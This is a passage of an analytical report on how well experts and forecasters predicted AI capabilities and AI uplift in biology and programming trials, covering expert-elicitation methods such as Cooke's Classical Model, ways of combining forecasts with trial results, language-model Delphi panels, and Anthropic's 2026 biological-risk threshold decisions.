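Some forecasters did expect fast progress, including the respondents to the survey of 2025 benchmark scores. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. The size of the underestimate therefore depends on which forecasters are asked, and Todd chose which forecasts to review.

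Forecasts about AI's use in the economy also do not all err in the same direction. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he judges that they were right. But forecasters underestimated revenue. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualized revenue by the end of that year, and Epoch AI put the actual figure at $30.4 billion. Revenue measures what customers will pay, so it can rise quickly even if they overestimate how much time AI saves them.

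### How well academics predict experiments

Forecasters may have overestimated AI's help in the two trials because people tend to overestimate the effects that researchers test. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analyzed 53,298 forecasts of 100 social science projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast still helped predict which effects would be larger. More confident forecasters were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) also reports that behavioral scientists systematically overestimate how well interventions work.

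An earlier study, *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017), tested who forecasts best. Nearly 10,000 online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, each offered one of 18 payments or forms of encouragement. Then 208 academics saw the results for three of these and forecast the other 15. The academics' average forecast had a 0.77 correlation with the results and was more accurate than the forecasts of 96% of the individual academics. Averaging just five people's forecasts greatly improved accuracy.

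That advantage appeared only across all 15 results. For several of them, most individuals did better than the average. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but not errors that everyone shares, so the median forecast for Active Site's trial could be far too high.

Academics who were more senior, more cited or had done research on the topic were no more accurate than the others. Students and online workers made larger errors in predicting how many points workers would score, but they were as good as the academics at ranking the payments and encouragements by effectiveness. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the online workers' forecasts, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.83 for the academics.

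Specialists may therefore be more useful for estimating an effect's size than for identifying the largest of several effects. But pressing keys is a task anyone can imagine doing, and DellaVigna and Pope caution that experts might have a larger advantage where details matter. The academics had also seen three results from the same task, while people forecasting Active Site's trial had no comparable baseline for novices.

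Evidence from other forecasts is mixed on whether expertise improves accuracy. *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* reports on two tournaments in which social scientists predicted trends such as political polarization and life satisfaction. On average they did no better than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Those with expertise in the subject were more accurate, but DellaVigna and Vivalt found no benefit from expertise in a field.

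### Comparison with the attack forecasts

Forecasts unrelated to attacks contain the same errors. Forecasters mostly underestimated what models can do in virology, hacking and mathematics, but overestimated how much AI would help people in the trials of novices in a laboratory and of experienced programmers.

Forecasters underestimated AI's abilities in many cases, but most of these cases depend on the same rapid progress since 2024. The evidence that they overestimated how much AI helps people comes from only two trials, both using models from the first half of 2025. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, both forecasts would be too high a quarter of the time. The two trials involved very different people, so inexperience alone cannot explain why AI helped less than forecasters expected.

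Timing may also explain more of the contrast than the difference between what AI can do and how much it helps people. Forecasters of abilities had to predict future models, while forecasters of the two trials were judging models that already existed. The same person could underestimate how fast AI will improve and overestimate what people can do with it today.

High benchmark scores may have encouraged forecasters to overestimate how much AI would help. Righetti, in a post for METR, writes that Active Site's result suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone, and Becker and colleagues think benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in ordinary programming. High scores cannot explain why forecasters also underestimated future scores, so the two errors probably have different causes.

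## How much weight elicited estimates should carry after these misses

Experts' forecasts of when AI would match virologists at troubleshooting were five years too late, which is a good reason to distrust the other dates they predicted. But this error is only weak evidence about the accuracy of their estimates of how often people succeed without AI, how much AI helps them and how much harm follows.

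This defense doesn't apply to the virologists' estimate of unaided success in Active Site's trial. They expected 30% of novices to finish without AI, but only 6.6% did, so they misjudged how often novices fail at the laboratory work itself. That error concerns unaided beginners, and it doesn't show that virologists would misjudge what a trained colleague could do or which of two procedures is more likely to fail.

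No outcome has tested the estimates of harm. A forecaster's record of predicting AI results such as benchmark scores, whether good or bad, should have little effect on how much weight we give their estimate of how many people an epidemic would kill.

All this favors asking experts to estimate each factor separately. Murray and colleagues point out that numerical estimates make errors easier to find. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses don't change, reviewers know that something in the model is wrong. When the factors have been estimated separately, analysts can replace the one that was wrong, for example with a measured success rate, and keep the others. However, someone still has to decide how to combine the factors. Experts may agree with every estimate and still reject the total, because simple multiplication ignores that profitable attacks attract more attackers and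 that heavy losses make defenders spend more.

### Asking about abilities instead of dates

Conditional forecasts avoid the error about dates, because analysts can use them whenever the condition is met. But everyone has to interpret the condition the same way, which is hard to ensure. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated SaferAI's study of ransom attacks with language models playing the experts. The instructions listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, then asked for the average ransom from successful attacks. The human experts had answered for victims who pay, but most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, which is the average if victims who pay nothing are included. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to remove the ambiguity, all the simulated experts started close to $550,000, more than three times as high.

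The two surveys of epidemic risk agreed more closely when their conditions described what people can do than when they described test scores, which suggests that the first kind of condition works better. But only a trial can show that novices have reached a given success rate, while a test score is available within days of a model's release.

### Correcting for a known direction of error

Forecasters have tended to overestimate how much AI helps people, but the evidence does not show how far an analyst should lower a given forecast of uplift. In Active Site's trial, the superforecasters' median for the AI group was about three times the result, the whole panel's was five times and the virologists' was nearly eight times. In METR's programming trial, outside experts expected a large time saving, but the developers took longer with AI. No scaling factor could have corrected that forecast, because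 a scaled-down saving is still a saving.

The size of a correction also depends on whether the analyst subtracts the earlier error or divides by the ratio of forecast to result. The panel's forecast for unaided novices was 5.4 percentage points too high, or 1.8 times the result. For a new forecast of 8%, subtracting 5.4 points gives 2.6%, while dividing by 1.8 gives 4.4%.

Forecasters who know about an earlier error may already have corrected for it. After learning the trial's result, the panel predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat. Dividing that by five to correct for the earlier error would give 1.4%, well below what novices achieved without AI in 2025.

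For forecasts of what models can do, the correction would go the other way, towards earlier dates and higher scores. Here too, the direction of the correction is clearer than its size, since respondents who forecast five benchmark scores for 2025 were almost exactly right on two of them. A cautious analyst would move the central estimate a little and extend the range mainly on the side where past outcomes have fallen.

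### Widening ranges

Experts' ranges are usually too narrow. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, meaning that true values fell inside their ranges about as often as they had implied.

Widening every expert's range by the same amount would help correct ranges that are too narrow, but it would also penalize the minority who were already accurate. Another option is to let disagreement between experts widen the combined range. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts thought very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities they gave to each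 value spreads the combined forecast from 0 to 11, which better reflects what the two know. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaging endpoints failed a test of statistical accuracy in 18 of 33 studies.

Combining experts' whole distributions also gives a better best guess than averaging their central estimates. Cooke and colleagues describe a question that asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 ground beef samples tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The experts' central estimates averaged 533, while the middle of their combined distribution was close to 200.

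Across 49 studies, averaging the experts' central estimates produced errors 1.46 times as large as those from combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from combining them with more weight on the better experts. These ratios imply that the extra weight reduced the error by only about another 12%. Most of the improvement came from using every expert's full distribution, which doesn't require knowing which experts are better.

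Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, explains why averaging experts' single-number estimates works badly. A few experts are wrong by enormous amounts, and this happens often enough that adding more people can make the average worse. Larger and more diverse panels do help when experts give probability distributions instead.

These results may not carry over fully to the AI surveys, which mostly report the median respondent. A median is much less sensitive than an average to a few extreme answers, but it discards what each person said about their own uncertainty. Parry and colleagues asked their panel for several quantiles, so they could combine the full distributions and publish the result.

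### Weighting experts by past accuracy

Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives experts more weight if they do well on calibration questions. These come from the experts' own field, and the analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values that the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true answer should fall below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle intervals and one above the highest.

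The model scores how well the actual counts match this pattern, using the p-value of a statistical test. It also scores how narrow the expert's distributions are. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose first score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weights won in 32 when they scored both methods on the questions that had set the weights, which is an easy test. In a harder test, they set the weights using 80% of the questions and scored both methods on the rest, and performance weights won in 26. Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies, including those 33, and performance weights won in 42. If the methods were equally good, that would happen by luck about once in five million tries.

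The weighted forecasts won because they were narrower, not better calibrated. On new questions, their average accuracy score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. The loss in calibration is small, but a policymaker who mainly fears overconfidence has less to gain from weighting than the 42 wins suggest. The benefit also depended on having at least one very good expert on the panel.

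Earlier checks by other researchers had mixed results. According to Colson and Cooke's review, one found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Of two later checks by another pair of researchers, one found a significant advantage across 28 studies and the other found no significant advantage across 40. Colson and Cooke object that these checks were biased against the method because they removed one question at a time, and removing a question raises the weight of the experts who did badly on it. The objection is sound, though Cooke invented the method and has an interest in the outcome.

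Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are more accurate because of skill or luck. They randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, which would make no difference if accuracy were luck. The real panels differed from the shuffled ones far more than chance would explain, so at least part of the skill persists from question to question. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that forecasting skill does not correlate with citations or status, and DellaVigna and Pope found much the same among academics.

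*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that ten questions are too few to tell whether experts are calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. It also cites evidence that weighting experts equally does about as well as the alternatives, or only slightly worse.

This problem is worse for AI forecasts because the overall pace of progress links their outcomes. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated questions with linked outcomes and found that a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts could reject up to 68%.

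Calleo also derives a limit on how much linked questions can reveal. If there are *N* questions and the correlation between any two outcomes, relative to what the expert expected, is at least *ρ*, they are worth at most this many independent questions:

*N* / (1 + 0.27 × (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Parry and colleagues scored their panel on 12 questions about the same 153 participants. Nobody has measured the correlation between those outcomes, but if it were 0.5, the 12 questions would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.25, an unlimited number of questions about the same trial would be worth no more than about 15 independent ones.

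This trial is not a reason to give virologists' estimates less weight on every subject. A useful set of calibration questions would cover unrelated outcomes, such as failure rates in teaching laboratories, results from past training studies and scores on several kinds of AI test. It would also score the four judgments separately, because someone who predicts benchmark scores well may know nothing about how beginners learn.

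### Mixed panels and repeated surveys

Mixing specialists with superforecasters limits the error from trusting the wrong group. For unaided novices in Active Site's trial, averaging the superforecasters' 8% with the virologists' 30% gives 19%, which is much less accurate than the superforecasters' estimate but more accurate than the virologists'. On the AI questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the specialists were more accurate, so a mixture would have improved on the superforecasters. Both times, the better group alone would have been more accurate than a mixed panel, but nobody could have known beforehand which group that would be.

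Specialists can also explain where novices tend to fail, which an average of estimates does not capture, and everyone can then estimate how often those failures happen. A panel that shares its reasons might be more accurate than the average of two separate groups, although neither the trial survey nor the tournament tested this.

Some direct evidence supports repeating a survey after each major result. When Parry and colleagues told forecasters how the trial had turned out, the forecasters lowered their estimates of the chance that novices could produce a virus from start to finish notably more than their estimates of epidemic risk. This difference is sensible because the trial tested novices.

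But the second survey showed respondents one another's answers along with the trial's result. It would be better to show people the new result, collect their revised estimates in private, and only then share one another's answers. Analysts could then see how much of the agreement came from the evidence.

### Combining a forecast with a trial result

Once a trial's result is available, analysts can average it with the earlier forecast, giving more weight to the more precise of the two. They should average ratios on a logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling are equally large changes.

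The panel's median forecasts for Active Site's trial imply that AI would multiply novices' success by 2.25. Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis estimates a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.81 and 0.35, and the trial's range implies a standard deviation of about 0.32 on the log scale. The published medians do not give a standard deviation for the forecast, so this example assumes 0.5, which means the forecaster is 95% sure that the true ratio lies between about 0.8 and 6.

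The weight of each estimate is one divided by its standard deviation squared, which gives 4 for the forecast and about 9.8 for the trial. The weighted average is

(4 × 0.81 + 9.8 × 0.35) / 13.8 ≈ 0.48

and converting back from logarithms gives a ratio of about 1.6.

| Assumed standard deviation of the forecast | Share of weight on the forecast | Combined ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 1.9 | 1.28 to 2.78 |
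| 0.5 | 29% | 1.6 | 0.96 to 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 9% | 1.5 | 0.82 to 2.69 |

Doubling the forecast's uncertainty barely changes the combined estimate, because the trial already has most of the weight. Halving it matters more, because the combined range then excludes a ratio of 1. The analysis then appears to show that AI helps, even though the trial did not show this and the extra certainty comes entirely from the confidence assumed for the forecasters. When nobody knows how uncertain a panel was, it is safer to assume too much uncertainty than too little.

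The method treats the forecast's error as random. If the analyst believes that such panels usually overestimate AI's effect by 50%, the analyst should first lower the forecast from 2.25 to 1.5, which gives a combined ratio of about 1.4. The two inputs also don't measure exactly the same thing, because the panel forecast completion of all three core tasks. Using Hong and colleagues' estimate for those tasks, 1.32, gives a combined ratio of about 1.5.

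A combined ratio still needs a baseline. Without AI, 6.6% of novices finished, so a ratio of 1.6 means that about four more in every hundred would finish with it, far fewer than the 15 the panel expected. Both inputs to the ratio concern models from mid-2025, so an estimate for a model released in late 2026 would need a further judgment about how much the newer model adds, and a wider range.

### What a trial leaves to judgment

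Active Site tested one group of people on one set of tasks with one generation of models. Hong and colleagues warn that the result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, or of what models can do with specialized tools built on them. They also simplified some tasks, particularly the cloning.

Applying the trial's ratio to other people is a judgment, and sometimes a bad one. If 80% of trained biologists could already do a task, a ratio of 1.6 would imply that an impossible 128% could do it with AI. The trial can't show whether AI would make such people faster, fill a gap in their skills or not help them at all.

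Trials may be "first among equals", as Righetti puts it in his post for METR. One way to combine them with expert judgment is to use a trial as the starting point for the next elicitation. Researchers could show experts the rates measured for novices and ask how much higher or lower they expect the rates to be for a technician, a team or a newer model. Experts would then not have to guess the novice baseline and could concentrate on differences between groups that they may know well.

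### Panels of language models

Human panels are hard to convene repeatedly. Lorenz and Fritz say a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. They tested whether language models could stand in for the experts by prompting a model to answer in five roles, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in attackers' behavior, and having a model summarize the answers between rounds. The reported runs cost about $530 in total.

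Researchers tested the accuracy of panels of AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, by hiding one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, showing the panel how the other agents had done, and asking for the missing score. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1's and Claude Opus 4.1's estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real scores, and their average error was about 5 points. Guessing the other agents' average score would have been off by 12 to 20 points. Memory doesn't explain the models' accuracy, because they did much worse when asked for Cybench scores without seeing the other agents' results.

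The simulated experts were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen.

That weakness matters for estimates of harm because nearly all of them are extrapolations. Filling a gap in a list of known scores is much easier than estimating how many criminals would take up a new tool. Lorenz and Fritz's repeat of the ransom study gives the following medians for a model that can solve the hardest test problem.

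| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts (the two multiplied) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two simulated panels' estimates of total attempts differ by a factor of about 19, but the panels predicted benchmark scores about equally well. We therefore can't use the benchmark results to decide which panel to believe about attackers, or whether either is right, and there are no known values to check their estimates against.

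Agreement with human experts is not a much better check. In SaferAI's pilot study, two groups of human experts differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5 points of one group, so it could not also be close to the other.

Answers from five roles played by one model are also not independent. In the ransom study, different roles on the same model gave answers 2.4 points apart, and discussion reduced this to 0.5 points. The same role on two different models differed by 4.8 points, and discussion hardly changed that. Discussion also sometimes spread mistakes. One simulated expert first answered $575,000, based on the intended reading of the ransom question, then cut its estimate to $275,000 after seeing the panel's lower estimates.

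Simulated panels are more useful for testing a questionnaire than for replacing the people who answer it. In an afternoon, a researcher can run the questionnaire on several models, find the questions on which their answers differ widely, and either rewrite those questions or have the human experts focus on them.

### Anthropic's biology decisions in 2026

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before the evidence is available. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It meets the higher one if it could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new kind of weapon.

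In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced groups significant help with new weapons, and rated that risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty". Opus 4.6 already had enhanced protections against its use for known weapons, including filters that check conversations in real time.

In June, Anthropic treated Claude Fable 5 as meeting the lower threshold but not the higher one in *Claude Fable 5*, the document released with the model. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusion on both thresholds for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it decided, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the higher threshold, and it kept the same biological safeguards for Fable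 5.1, the version for general use.

Treating these models as meeting the lower threshold does not conflict with Active Site's finding of no significant benefit for novices. These models are newer than the ones it tested, and missing safeguards could contribute to a mass killing, while unneeded ones would block some legitimate research questions. If, for illustration, the harm that safeguards would prevent is 50 times the harm they would do, they are worthwhile when there is more than a 2% chance that the model gives attackers serious help. That decision does not depend on whether the best estimate of the uplift ratio is 1.5 or 1.6.

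Assessments against the higher threshold depend more on a few people's opinions. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September release, says these assessments have drifted from formal tests towards "vibe checks" because models kept getting top scores on the formal tests. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but finds the evidence thin. Its reviewers think the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. They also estimate that people had two to ten times the model's resources in one biological design task, which could make the model look weaker than it is.

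The reviewers want Anthropic to use more experts and to let outsiders examine the unpublished evidence, since Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. Anthropic could also ask its experts to predict the results of planned trials and publish how accurate the predictions were. This would show whether the experts tend to overestimate or underestimate what models can do for people, though not whether they are right about new weapons.
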